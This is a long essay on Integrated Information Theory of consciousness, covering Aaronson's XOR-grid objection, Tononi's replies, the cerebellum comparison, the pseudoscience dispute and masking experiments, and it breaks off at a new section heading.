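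No system larger than a single unit can reach this upper bound. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that overlapping sets of units limit one another's integrated information. For example, if every unit copies its own state, each has the maximum possible integrated information over itself, 1 ibit, but no larger set has any because its parts already account for everything it does. They also find that Φ can be largest when sets with equally large causes and effects have equal integrated information. Random wiring can't achieve this, so they expect the highest values in densely connected, grid-like systems.

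One of the systems they tested was a seven-unit decoder for a Hamming code, another error-correcting code. At each step, the units move to the valid code word closest to their current state. Unlike the decoder in a DVD player, this one acts on itself, because the corrected word replaces the original.

The Φ of Mayeux's ring grows more slowly than the upper bound, though he had hoped to prove that it grows as fast. This is because only arcs and the whole ring count. A ring of 20 units has 341 of these, out of more than a million subsets. He confirmed this pattern by checking every subset in rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units, but has not proved it for every size.

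If the brain's complex had only 1,000 units but a Φ close to the upper bound, a ring would need on the order of 10¹⁵⁰ units to match it. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect "hyper-astronomical" values in the back of the cortex, where they think neurons form a dense lattice. Aaronson's circuit would clearly have a higher Φ than a brain by the 2004 measure. Under IIT 4.0, the ring's Φ has no upper limit, but nobody has shown that a ring anyone could build would have a higher Φ than a brain.

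This is of limited help to IIT's defenders. They expect the cortex to have a high Φ partly because of its regular, grid-like wiring, and a dense grid of logic gates could have the same kind of wiring without doing anything that a brain does.

### From a large Φ to a refutation

Given Mayeux's theorem, a defender of IIT 4.0 can't answer Aaronson by saying that the exclusion postulate disqualifies all such circuits, that feedforward wiring explains the high values, or that a circuit must be densely connected to have a high Φ. But inferring from these results that IIT is false requires more than mathematics.

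A physical version of Mayeux's ring might not be a complex. Mayeux's ring consists of indivisible units with nothing around them, but a real XOR gate contains transistors, and IIT requires a search for the scale of description with the highest φ. The ring's φ is below 8 ibits, so something at another scale could easily have a higher one. By Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's bound, four tightly connected parts can have a φ of up to 12. If one of the gates contained a cluster with a higher φ than the ring's, the ring as a whole would no longer be a complex. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out how to do this search for a real object. A critic could reply that IIT is meant to apply to any possible system, so it is enough that the ring could exist in principle.

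A critic also needs the premise that a higher Φ means more consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues identify Φ with the quantity of consciousness, so the premise is part of IIT 4.0 as published. Barrett and colleagues think IIT could drop this premise and keep much of the rest. They would describe a conscious state by several quantities, including how much its contents change over time and how complex its structure is. On their view, simple circuits with a high Φ cast doubt on the usefulness of Φ, but not on all of IIT. This change addresses only the amount of consciousness, because the ring would still be a complex and so would still have some experience.

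Finally, the critic has to assume that the circuit isn't conscious, or is at least much less conscious than a person. Aaronson openly takes this as a common-sense premise. Tononi rejects it and accepts that even a plain square grid of XOR gates would be conscious.

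## A silent grid of logic gates

Aaronson thought that a theory with such consequences must be wrong. In 2014 Tononi sent him a 14-page reply, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*. As Aaronson recounts, Tononi agreed that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious. He added that a flat square grid of XOR gates, each connected only to its nearest neighbours, would be conscious too, even if none of the gates switched on.

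Tononi defended this partly by appealing to IIT's axioms. Aaronson answered that he couldn't see how they lead to Φ rather than some other quantity. Tononi had also criticised him for using an out-of-date version of Φ, and Aaronson asked why there would be new versions if the axioms determined the formula. The question is still fair, because a long ring of XOR gates can have a tiny Φ or an enormous one depending on the formula. Tononi also made a new argument, which starts from the experience of looking at a blank wall.

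### Why inactive gates count

An XOR gate stays off if all its inputs are off, so a grid of these gates that starts with every gate off never changes. The philosopher Pruss (2024) notes that a large enough grid can still have a lot of integrated information by Aaronson's simplified measure.

This is possible because IIT's formulas depend on what a unit would do in other circumstances. A silent smoke alarm is evidence that there is no smoke only if the alarm works, because one with a flat battery would be silent either way. Similarly, suppose both units in the earlier two-unit loop are off. Each still determines the other's next state, so φ is 2 ibits, as it was when one unit was on. If A were broken and stuck off, its next state wouldn't depend on B, and φ would be zero.

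Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, make the same distinction for the brain, between inactive neurons, which are silent but would fire if their inputs changed, and inactivated neurons, which can't affect anything. They predict that a dark sky should still look extended when activity in the visual cortex is at its background level. Experiments on silent neurons might test this.

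Albantakis and colleagues stress that a change in the units' activity changes the structure of causes and effects even if the wiring stays the same. Haun and Tononi simulated a row of eight units and switched on four in the middle. The same sets of units still had causes and effects of their own, but some of the relations between them became stronger and others weaker. They compare this to a bright patch appearing on a dark background.

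A critic may find it hard to believe that unused causal power could amount to a feeling, since feeling anything seems to require that something happen. Pruss doubts that supporters of IIT will be impressed by the complaint that a silent grid isn't conscious, because every part of the grid affects the rest, which is just what they think consciousness requires. The grid only illustrates a disagreement about the theory's basic idea.

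### From a blank wall to a grid

Tononi's argument begins with a person looking at a blank screen. In this seemingly empty experience, the person is aware of many places on the screen at once, and of which are higher, further left or close together, without having to work any of it out. According to IIT, something physical must specify all these relations through its causal power. Tononi argues that a grid can do this, whether its units are on or off. On his account, the grid creates space "from its own intrinsic perspective", rather than only representing it to an outside observer.

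One could doubt the first step. A reader of Aaronson's blog suggested that people work out many of the relations between points only when they pay attention to them, and cited experiments in which people take in more about something the longer they see it. Haun and Tononi accept that introspection is too coarse to pick out individual relations, and say that we infer the relations are present in experience as the best explanation. That inference seems reasonable for the general feeling that a wall extends in all directions, but it is much less secure for the distances between thousands of pairs of points that nobody has noticed.

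Haun and Tononi also tried to say exactly which relations make space feel extended. They use the word "spot" for any region we can pick out, from a single star to the whole night sky, and describe four properties:

- Every spot overlaps itself.
- Every spot partly overlaps other spots, and what they share is also a spot ("connection").
- Overlapping spots together make up a larger spot ("fusion").
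- Every spot contains smaller spots or lies inside larger ones ("inclusion").

They then looked for the same relations among the parts of a grid.

### Which parts of a grid count

Picture nine units in a square, each connected in both directions to the units directly above, below and beside it.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A | B | C |
| Middle | D | E | F |
| Bottom | G | H | I |

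As with the ring of XOR gates, a set of units counts only if it has causes and effects that its parts can't account for. Under Barrett and colleagues' rule for regular networks like this one, a set counts if every way of dividing it in two cuts a direct connection between its members.

| Set | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AB | Yes | A and B are neighbours |
| ABDE | Yes | Every way of dividing it cuts a connection |
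| AI | No | The opposite corners have no direct connection |
| ABI | No | I comes away from AB without a cut |

On Haun and Tononi's account, ABDE would correspond to a spot in the top left of a felt space, and BCEF to a spot in the top right. The two overlap on BE and together make up ABCDEF, and both of these would also correspond to spots. AB lies inside ABDE. The distance between A and C corresponds to ABC, the smallest patch that contains both.

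Haun and Tononi did the full calculation only for their row of eight units, A to H, because a row is easier to compute than a square grid. Each unit tends to keep its own state and affects its neighbours more weakly. With all eight off, 133 of the 255 possible sets counted. A row of eight has only 36 unbroken stretches, so Barrett and colleagues' rule is too strict. For instance, BDE counts even though it leaves out C, presumably because B and D both act on C. Exactly 133 of the 255 sets have no gap wider than one unit.

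These extra sets make the match with felt space less exact. BDE has its causes and effects in CDE, so it picks out the same region as CDE, and CDF picks out that region too. Haun and Tononi propose a one-to-one correspondence between the parts of an experience and the parts of the causal structure, but nothing in the experience of a wall obviously corresponds to having the same spot three times.

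Still, the relations match fairly well. Of the 133 sets, 117 had the connections, fusions and inclusions that Haun and Tononi were looking for. They also scrambled the connections between units at random, keeping the number of units and connections the same. This raised the number of sets that counted to 153, but none had the full pattern of relations. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) report that a map without connections between neighbouring units also lacks these relations. Tononi's camera chip is a map of this kind.

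The calculations don't fully cover Tononi's conscious grid. Haun and Tononi only sketched a flat grid, examined three patches in one corner, and deliberately left out Φ. They also didn't use XOR gates, which behave differently. In Mayeux's ring, neither a single gate nor a pair of neighbours counts, because an XOR gate's other inputs can always reverse its state. The smallest parts of an XOR grid may therefore not match the smallest parts of felt space.

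### Seeing a wall and being a wall

Aaronson objected that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall doesn't, just as being able to smell a rose doesn't mean that the rose can smell you. This misses the point of Tononi's argument, which is about the visual cortex, not the wall. Many areas of the visual cortex have grid-like wiring. Haun and Tononi cite evidence that people with extensive damage to these areas on one side of the brain lose half of their visual space, typically without being aware of it. If the causal structure of such a grid is what makes experience spatial, a grid of gates with the same structure should also have a spatial experience. Aaronson later apologised for suggesting that Tononi had argued anything so silly, but said he hadn't been able to find a better reading.

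Even on the better reading, the argument doesn't show that a grid on its own would experience anything. In a brain, the grid is supposed to be part of a much larger complex, and evidence from brain damage shows only that it contributes to the experience of space there. To conclude that a grid on its own is conscious, we have to assume strong IIT. The blank wall may therefore help explain what a grid would experience if IIT were true, but it gives someone who doubts IIT little reason to think the grid is conscious.

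### A row of gates and a rope

Aaronson preferred a different objection, that looking at a rope is also a structured experience. Some points on the rope are further left than others, and some lie between two others. The points even have a natural order from one end to the other, which the points on a wall lack. Yet by the measure he used, the Φ of a row of gates stays small however long the row is, and he took IIT to imply that the row isn't conscious. Why should the experience of a wall support consciousness in a grid if the experience of a rope doesn't support it in a row?

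He expected the objection that a row isn't integrated enough, but pointed out that a square grid isn't very integrated either. Its Φ is roughly the square root of the number of gates. For 100 gates, that is about a tenth of the information the grid can hold, and for a million gates it is about a thousandth.

In a follow-up post, Aaronson objected to a theory on which a grid is vastly more conscious than a human brain but a row is not conscious at all. He compared it to a theory of temperature on which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun but a popsicle is colder, as one would expect. He said he did not object to a theory on which everything is slightly conscious.

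Aaronson overstated the contrast between the row and the grid, because a small Φ isn't zero. If the gates in a row act on each other in both directions, every cut destroys something, so the row has a φ above zero. It might still break up into smaller complexes, but then those would have some slight experience. Haun and Tononi also later conceded part of his point. Their main example is a row, and they argue that it has the structure of a one-dimensional space, much like the felt length of a rope. Mayeux's ring, which is a row of gates with its ends joined, is a complex and can have an enormous Φ. Under IIT 4.0, then, a system can be highly conscious without having two dimensions. This makes the theory less arbitrary, but it will hardly reassure Aaronson, because it implies that rings of gates can be conscious as well as grids.

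### A chain of units and the flow of time

Overlap and inclusion can't be all there is to the feeling of space, because periods of time have them too. Monday to Wednesday overlaps Tuesday to Thursday, and together they make up Monday to Thursday, which includes both. Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) try to account for the difference between how time and space feel in *Why does time feel the way it does?*

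Comolatti and colleagues simulated a row of seven units in which each unit acts strongly on its neighbour on one side and only weakly on its neighbour on the other. Of the 127 possible sets, 79 counted, again the number of sets with no gap wider than one unit. In the row that stands for space, a set usually has its causes and effects in the same units, but in the directed chain they are shifted. CDEF, for example, has its cause in DEF and its effect in CDE. They match this shift to the feeling that each moment is slipping into the past. When someone hears the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the first three are still present in the experience, but as notes that have just gone by.

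Another set of units, outside the complex, delays incoming sounds by different amounts and passes them to the chain, so nothing has to travel along the chain itself. At any moment, the chain's seven units hold a record of about the last 210 milliseconds, 30 for each unit. In the researchers' words, time is "a structure, not a process", and the whole experience of flow corresponds to one state of the chain, lasting about 30 milliseconds.

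The chain is consistent with the rule that a feedforward system has a φ of zero. Its units have weak backward connections, and Comolatti and colleagues assume that it belongs to a larger complex. They don't know where in the brain such chains are, though they suggest the auditory cortex. They also chose which features of the network to match to which features of experience. A shifted overlap might just as well correspond to the feeling of a slope, and we can't determine which match is right from the calculation alone.

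### Whether the silent grid is only minimally conscious

In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues defended IIT against Aaronson by arguing that a silent grid would be barely conscious. They accept that its Φ would grow without limit as it got larger. (Mayeux's lower bound covers a ring with every gate on, so this growth is expected but not proven for a silent square grid.) But they argue that the grid's experience would never change and would be of empty space, without objects or even a sense of time. On the measures they would use to describe consciousness, a silent grid would have a very high average Φ, no variation in its contents and very little complexity in their structure.

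The lack of change is the weaker of their two reasons. Barrett and colleagues write that a silent grid would have one experience when first assembled and no more while it stayed inactive. But according to Comolatti and colleagues, a system specifies a new structure at every tick of the clock, even if that structure is identical to the last. If a tick lasted 30 milliseconds, a grid left alone for an hour would have 120,000 identical experiences. On either account, the lack of change doesn't reduce the contents of any single experience, because under IIT those depend on the system's present state. Even a chain frozen in one state could presumably have a feeling of flow.

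We can also easily design a simple circuit that does change. Suppose we switch on one gate in Mayeux's ring with eight gates. At the next step three gates are on, and at the step after that a different three. After four steps, the only gate on is the one opposite the first, and after eight the cycle starts again. The ring remains a complex throughout, yet it does nothing we would normally associate with a mind.

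Their second reason, that the experience would be empty, is hard to reconcile with the argument from the blank wall. Haun and Tononi emphasise the "extraordinary richness" of empty space and think only an immense causal structure can account for it. Barrett and colleagues describe the same experience as minimal. Both could be right in different senses. A page with the same letter printed 3,000 times has many letters but little variety. Φ is more like the number of letters, while the complexity that Barrett and colleagues have in mind is more like the variety. They don't say how to calculate this complexity, and it might not exclude every strange case. They say it comes from uneven connections between a system's parts, but someone could build a large grid with uneven connections that was no more intelligent than a regular one.

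To make their defence, Barrett and colleagues give up IIT 4.0's claim that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. But they also suggest that average Φ could measure how intense an experience is. If so, a large silent grid would have an overwhelmingly intense experience of empty space, which does not seem minimal.

There may be no clear quantity to defend. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* asks what it could mean for a grid to have more consciousness than a person. It presumably doesn't mean that the grid has more experiences, or louder ones. It can't mean that the grid's experience rules out more possibilities, because even the experience of a blank wall rules out infinitely many. Tononi and his colleagues could answer that the amount of consciousness is the number and strength of the distinctions and relations in the experience. That answer is clear, but a large enough grid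 would have more of these than a person, and so would be more conscious, which is the conclusion Barrett and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Even without the claim about quantity, IIT implies that a silent grid experiences empty space if it is a complex. The dullness of that experience gives someone who finds this absurd no reason to change their mind.

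## Whether the cerebellum and the grid are judged by the same standard

In his 2014 reply to Aaronson, Tononi said the "primary test" of a theory of consciousness should be established facts about the brain, not intuitions about grids. His examples were that our consciousness depends on the cortex and not the cerebellum, and that it vanishes in dreamless sleep and some epileptic seizures. He offered the cerebellum as suggestive evidence for IIT.

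Aaronson objected that Tononi was using two standards. If the general agreement that the cerebellum isn't conscious can count for IIT, even though we have no report from the cerebellum itself, then the general agreement that a grid of XOR gates isn't conscious should count against it.

| System | What IIT implies | What most people would say | Can it report? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking adult | Conscious | Conscious | Yes | Reports, and each person's own experience |
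| Adult in dreamless sleep | Little or no experience | Unconscious | Only after waking | People remember nothing, perhaps because they forget |
| Cerebellum | Minute experiences at most | Unconscious | No, but its owner can | People without one still report experience |
| Feedforward copy of a brain | Unconscious | Opinions differ | Yes | Its reports, if we can trust them |
| Ordinary computer simulating a brain | Minute experiences in the hardware | Opinions differ | Yes | Its reports, if we can trust them |
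| Silent grid of XOR gates | Conscious, if it is a complex | Unconscious | No | None, unless we already accept the theory |

Aaronson said he would sooner believe in a conscious cerebellum than a conscious grid, because he could imagine neuroscientists discovering some hidden intelligence in the cerebellum. One of his readers asked which of the two Tononi would rather see destroyed. Another replied that the grid would experience only empty space and couldn't suffer, whereas destroying a cerebellum would harm the person it belonged to. So Tononi's choice wouldn't reveal much, because someone could care more about the cerebellum without thinking it was conscious.

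### Boiling water and ice

Tononi had warned against relying on common sense, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson answered with an imaginary thermometer. Suppose someone redefines temperature and builds a thermometer to measure it, and the thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice. Nobody would call this a discovery, because part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. We use water and ice to check the thermometer. Physicists did eventually define heat unexpectedly, in terms of moving molecules, but boiling water was still hotter than ice under their definition.

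He made the same point about continuous functions, which are roughly the ones we can draw without lifting the pen. The formal definition gives surprising results for some strange functions. But if a definition implied that a smooth curve had breaks and a staircase had none, mathematicians would reject it.

Aaronson thinks consciousness also has clear cases. Awake people are conscious, while rocks, walls and Microsoft Word aren't. A theory might surprise us about fetuses, coma patients, fish or future AI systems, because we don't already know whether they are conscious. But he thinks the grid is clearly not conscious, so a theory that says it is must be about something other than consciousness.

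Adam McKenty, another reader of the blog, objected that we have felt heat in many objects, but each of us has felt consciousness in only one. If the only hot thing anyone had ever touched were an electric kettle, which got hot only when plugged in and switched on, people might conclude that a frying pan could never be hot because it has no cord. Aaronson replied that the proper counterpart of heat is the set of observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence, rather than consciousness itself. That saves the analogy, but IIT is a theory of consciousness itself, not of those signs, and its defenders agree that a grid shows none of them.

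The philosopher David Chalmers, who also commented on Aaronson's post, doubted that clear cases give the word "consciousness" its meaning. He thinks it gets its meaning from each person's own experience. Clear cases probably do give "chair" its meaning, so if someone denied that ordinary chairs were chairs, we would suspect that they were using the word differently. But two people who disagree about whether Jesus was divine can mean the same thing by "divine". Similarly, someone who believes that nobody else is conscious may be irrational, but they aren't necessarily misusing the word. Tononi isn't necessarily misusing it either when he says that a grid is conscious.

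Aaronson suggested, half in jest, that the two sides adopt separate terms, "paradigm-case consciousness" and "IIT consciousness". *The Problem with Phi* similarly concludes that IIT is a theory of "protoconsciousness". If Chalmers is right, new terms wouldn't end the disagreement, because we could still ask whether there is anything it is like to be the grid.

In his answer to Chalmers, Aaronson argued more modestly that a theory that grossly violates intuition about the clear cases faces a severe and perhaps insurmountable obstacle, because we have little else to judge it by. The size of the obstacle depends on how reliable our intuitions are. We learn to recognise consciousness from faces, movements and speech. A grid that had experiences but no behaviour would look exactly like a grid without experiences, so we would have the same intuition about both, which makes the intuition weak evidence.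 But the same reasoning would protect a theory on which teacups are conscious, so IIT's defenders still need positive reasons to believe what the theory implies about grids.

### What patients' reports can show

A reader called Matt gave the most promising answer to the charge of a double standard. He pointed out that the evidence about the cerebellum concerns the consciousness of people who can talk. People who lose their cerebellum, or never had one, can still describe what they see and feel. An isolated grid can't report anything, so there is no comparable evidence about it. On this reading, Tononi was consistent, because he relied on reports where he had them and refused to rely on intuition where he didn't.

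IIT's success with these patients depends on where the border of a person's complex lies, which involves three values of φ. The numbers below are invented. The figure for the cerebellum is the highest φ of any set of units within it.

| Arrangement | φ of cortex | φ in cerebellum | φ of both together | Subjects, according to IIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum in small pieces | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | The person, plus minute subjects in the cerebellum |
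| Cerebellum integrated but separate | 10 | 8 | 0.05 | The person, plus a second subject in the cerebellum |
| Cerebellum and cortex joined | 10 | 8 | 12 | One subject that includes both |

If the cerebellum and cortex are joined, removing the cerebellum takes away part of the person's complex. If the cerebellum is in small pieces or contains a second subject, the person's complex survives intact. Patients' reports are therefore evidence against a joined cerebellum, although doctors could have missed a moderate change in experience. The reports would be the same in either of the other two cases.

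Aaronson replied to Matt that the cerebellum's low Φ supports IIT only if we infer that the cerebellum has no consciousness at all from the fact that it isn't the seat of ours. If appearances justify that inference, he argued, the grid's apparent lack of consciousness should also count as evidence against IIT.

He is wrong that IIT needs the inference, because the theory could correctly place the cerebellum outside a person's complex whether or not the cerebellum had experiences of its own. But his criticism does apply to anyone who cites the unconscious cerebellum as an established fact without adding that only the person's consciousness is at issue. If your cerebellum were a separate conscious being, you could never find this out at first hand, a point the neuroscientist Romain Brette makes about the stomach in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*.

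The cerebellum and the grid are more alike as test cases than either side suggests. We can ask of both what they contribute to a person's experience and whether they have experience of their own. On the first question, damage to the grid-like areas of the visual cortex takes away part of people's visual space, while losing the cerebellum has much less obvious effects on experience. IIT can claim some credit for both facts, though less than its defenders would like, because nobody has calculated φ for either structure. On the second question, we have only intuition and the theory. If IIT's defenders give no weight to the intuition that an isolated grid isn't conscious, they should claim no credit for agreeing with the intuition that the cerebellum isn't conscious either.

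Dreamless sleep falls somewhere between these cases. People who wake from it usually report nothing, but they would also report nothing if they had experiences and forgot them. Researchers can compare the sleeping brain with the same brain when it is awake or dreaming. If the sleeping brain lacks the activity that accompanies every experience the person reports, researchers can reasonably conclude that there was no experience to forget. This inference is weaker for the cerebellum, because it is built differently from the cortex, and it hardly applies to a grid of logic gates.

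### From people to grids

Most of IIT's defenders would say the theory's implications for grids need no direct evidence. Albantakis holds that we can test theories of consciousness only on ourselves, and should then extend the theory that best explains the human evidence to other systems. Chalmers accepts a version of this method. He thinks we would have good reason to believe a precise theory, even where it was counterintuitive, if it predicted all the clear data about consciousness, especially the data from our own experience, and was simpler than any other theory that did so.

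Scientists often reason like this. Brette gives the example of relativity, which implies that the passing of time depends on how fast you move. The idea is as strange as a conscious photodiode, but physicists can test it, whereas we have no independent way to find out whether a photodiode is conscious. This difference matters but isn't decisive, because physicists also use general relativity to describe the inside of a black hole, from which no signal can reach us. They take that description seriously because the theory has passed precise tests elsewhere.

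IIT hasn't passed comparable tests. Chalmers said in 2014 that it didn't yet meet his first condition, because nobody could measure a person's complete brain state, work out the experience IIT predicts and compare it with the one the person has. Nobody can do this yet. Barrett and colleagues report that researchers have so far computed only proxies, which share some features of IIT's quantities but don't approximate them.

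Chalmers also suggested a human case that might go against the theory. Someone who looks at a scene while listening to unrelated music has a rich experience, but the brain systems for sight and hearing may share very little information at that moment. The systems can still influence each other, which would raise their integrated information, but it isn't obvious that the increase would be large.

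In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) assess their accounts of felt space, time and objects by the same criteria Albantakis uses, including simplicity and consistency. They also predict that changing the causal structure of a brain area will change the corresponding experience even if activity and behaviour remain comparable. If experiments confirmed this, we would have good reason to think that the structure matters in people, but weaker reason to think that it is enough for experience outside a brain.

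Consistency is one criterion we can apply to systems that can't tell us whether they are conscious. Brette thinks IIT fails it. He imagines two identical photodiodes that have always been in the dark, each under a box. Someone will later lift one box but never the other. He argues that IIT counts only the photodiode whose box will be lifted as conscious, because only that one could encounter light, even though the two are physically the same. He describes a similar problem with a surgeon who silences neurons in the brain's colour areas by cooling them. He says IIT implies that whether the person is conscious of colour depends on whether the cooling is reversible.

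Albantakis replied in the comments on his post that, under IIT, only the current state of a system's surroundings matters, so what might happen later to the box or the cooling device is irrelevant. While the neurons are cold, nothing in the brain can change their state, and they contribute nothing to the experience, which removes the contradiction. She added that a simple photodiode, which only responds to light, has a Φ of zero with or without the box. The photodiode in the 2014 paper has feedback, but its Φ is positive for only some inputs. She said the researchers had left this out to avoid confusion.

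A consistent theory that fits every human case might still have rivals that fit equally well but have different implications for grids. For example, someone could add to IIT the condition that a complex needs at least a million units to be conscious. The modified theory would have the same implications as IIT for people, if the human complex is large enough, but not for a grid of a hundred gates. IIT's defenders can fairly reject the extra condition as arbitrary.

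Chalmers suggested a possible further axiom that is harder to dismiss: experiences are always available to a subject, who can use them. The brain uses visual information to recognise things, remember them and act, but a grid does nothing with its information. A theory with this axiom might agree with IIT about people but imply that the grid is unconscious. IIT's defenders could reply that we can imagine an experience that plays no further role, such as gazing at a wall for a moment and forgetting it at once. But the person could have used that experience, which may be all the axiom requires. Chalmers admits that he doesn't know what sort of use is required, so his proposal isn't yet a precise alternative. It does show that the argument from people to grids depends on whether IIT's list of axioms is complete.

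### Tiny networks that satisfy other theories

Theories other than IIT also have implausible implications for simple systems. In 2007, Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner put forward what they called the small network argument. They argued that a handful of neurons can usually implement the essentials of whatever mechanism a theory holds responsible for consciousness. The theory's supporters then have to say that this tiny network is conscious or explain what it lacks.

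In Albantakis's example for global workspace theory, two outer neurons connect to a small recurrent workspace. The network broadcasts information, so it should be conscious by the theory's stated criteria. Under recurrent processing theory, two neurons that signal to each other might be enough for consciousness. An example for a higher-order theory could be one unit that responds to light and a second that registers the state of the first.

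Workspace theorists generally deny that such networks are conscious, and Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues said in 1998 that even their own simple model wasn't a full description of a conscious workspace. Theorists could avoid the problem by limiting the theory to healthy adult humans and claiming only that a workspace is enough for consciousness in them, but the theory would then not cover infants, animals or machines.

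Albantakis argues that supporters of any complete theory must count some very simple system as conscious, however odd this seems, because if a theory gives sufficient conditions for consciousness, some simplest system will meet them. She considers it unscientific to add a minimum size or a requirement of living tissue merely because this result is uncomfortable. She adds that IIT at least provides a way to distinguish a minimal conscious system from a rich one. Global workspace theory lacks a principle for deciding which of several overlapping workspaces is conscious, or how a small one differs from a large one.

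She is right that a complete theory must have a simplest conscious system, but that system needn't be tiny. The simplest known free-living bacteria have several hundred genes, and biologists didn't choose that number to stop smaller things from counting as alive. A theory of consciousness might similarly require a set of abilities that no handful of neurons could have.

The small network argument also helps IIT less against Aaronson's objection than it might appear to. Albantakis defends the idea that very simple systems can have a minimal amount of experience, which Aaronson said he could accept. Aaronson objects to a theory that allows something that does almost nothing to be far more conscious than a person, and the argument doesn't show that other theories allow this.

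### The dispute over pseudoscience

On 15 September 2023, researchers posted an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to Zimmer (2025) in The New York Times, 124 experts signed it. They were responding partly to publicity about a large experiment testing IIT against global workspace theory. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes the letter's complaint that, on some interpretations of IIT, "even plants may be conscious". The signatories said that many people considered such claims untestable, and that the label should apply until the theory "as a whole" could be tested. They didn't say that IIT lacked all intellectual merit.

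Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that Seth found the label inflammatory. Christof Koch, who defends IIT, said the theory might be empirically wrong, which implies that evidence could count against it. Hoel also defended the theory, in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, even though he had published work on its failures and limits since doing his doctorate with Tononi. He objected to a panel of experts trying to settle an open debate by declaring some ideas misinformation.

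In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues argue that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. They say it is impossible to calculate Φ for a person because this would mean considering every component of the brain at every scale of space and time, perhaps from quantum events to whole regions and from nanoseconds to days. They also point out that IIT ascribes consciousness to logic gates that do nothing. Since this consciousness would have no observable consequences, they say that calling the gates conscious is no different from saying that they have souls. They worry that such ideas could influence decisions about abortion, unresponsive patients and the welfare of insects or AI systems.

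Klincewicz and colleagues accept that a claim can be scientific even if current methods can't test it. They also accept IIT-inspired research on the complexity of brain activity, but say it doesn't test the theory's core.

Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal. Zimmer quotes them describing the open letter as having "much fervor and little fact" and accusing the new article of merely adding "a philosophy-of-science veneer". Àlex Gómez-Marín and Seth published a separate comment on the dispute that year. In 2026, Barrett, Seth and their colleagues wrote that IIT does imply a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout nature, but that this isn't a problem for the theory.

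One of the two difficulties in the critics' case is that nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. This is a serious weakness, especially if Φ isn't well defined for real systems, but it doesn't make every consequence of the theory untestable. Physicists can't calculate the path of every molecule in a gas, yet they can test what their theory implies about its pressure. Likewise, researchers can test what IIT implies about which connections matter to experience without knowing the value of Φ.

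The other difficulty is that nobody can check whether an isolated grid is conscious, since a conscious grid and an unconscious one would behave identically. The comparison with souls is fair on this point. It is less fair to IIT as a whole, because the theory ties consciousness to particular physical features, and experiments on people could show that these are the wrong ones.

IIT's rivals face this difficulty too. Herzog, who helped devise the small network argument, also contributed to the 2025 critique. If the earlier argument is right, most theories of consciousness imply that some tiny system is conscious, though nobody could check its experience and the theories' supporters usually avoid saying that it is conscious.

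## Experiments on human brains that could separate the theories

Human brains offer the best chance of testing theories of consciousness against one another because people, unlike a grid of logic gates, can say what they see. The results so far have ruled out few theories, mostly because the measurements test the theories' claims only indirectly.

### Masking and the first feedforward sweep

Lamme's theory implies that nobody sees a picture until later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones such as V1, where the first sweep through the cortex begins. Researchers can test this with visual masking, in which a second picture, the mask, makes the first one invisible.

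*Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* reviews single-cell recordings from the visual areas of primates. In V1, a mask generally spared the first 100 milliseconds of a cell's response to the target and suppressed what came later. The early activity reflected simple features, such as the direction of lines, while the later activity distinguished a figure from its background. Only the later activity was stronger when the animals indicated they had seen the target.

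In 2007 Johannes Fahrenfort, Steven Scholte and Lamme found a similar pattern in people. They showed participants a square that differed from its background only in texture, and recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). When a mask followed the square, participants did no better than chance at detecting it. Visual areas beyond V1 still responded early, but the later signals that the researchers attributed to feedback were missing.

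The first sweep can affect behaviour by itself, as Lamme's view allows. In the experiment with two arrows, people respond faster to the second arrow if the first pointed the same way, even when they never saw the first.

But the mask takes away people's ability to report the target as well as their experience of it. Global workspace theorists can say that the mask stops the target's signal from reaching the workspace, and that the lost feedback matters only because it would have strengthened this signal. On that account, feedback helps cause the conscious experience but doesn't constitute it.

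Researchers need to prevent report without preventing feedback to separate the two accounts. One way to try is to use the attentional blink: people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of pictures often miss the second if it comes shortly after the first, because they are still occupied with the first. Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual integration without conscious access*, combined the attentional blink with masking. They showed people fragments that can be perceived as a single surface, and trained a computer program to detect from the EEG whether the brain had put the fragments together. Both methods made people worse at saying whether the surface was there. Masking also removed the evidence of the surface from the EEG, whereas the attentional blink left it largely intact.

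Lamme can say that people in the attentional blink see the surface but can't report it. Workspace theorists can say that the brain assembles the surface unconsciously, and that people see it only if it reaches the workspace. The experiment shows that the brain can integrate a picture that people fail to report, but not whether they experience it. Asking them doesn't settle this, since both sides expect them to say they saw nothing.

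It is also uncertain whether the missing activity came from feedback. *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* describes a model of spiking neurons that separates a figure from its background using only feedforward connections. Its title suggests another explanation of masking, in which neurons that respond to the mask inhibit their neighbours. But removing feedback to V1 in animals reduces the later activity, so feedback probably plays some part. Even if feedback explained all the missing activity, Doerig and colleagues would object that a feedforward network could give the same reports in the same trials.

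Masking is weaker evidence for IIT than for recurrent processing theory. A mask interrupts signals but leaves the connections in place, and φ depends on what those connections could do as well as on the brain's present state. IIT's defenders would expect the experience to change when the pattern of activity changes, but nearly everyone else would too, so such a change gives little support to IIT in particular.

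### How far a pulse spreads through the cortex

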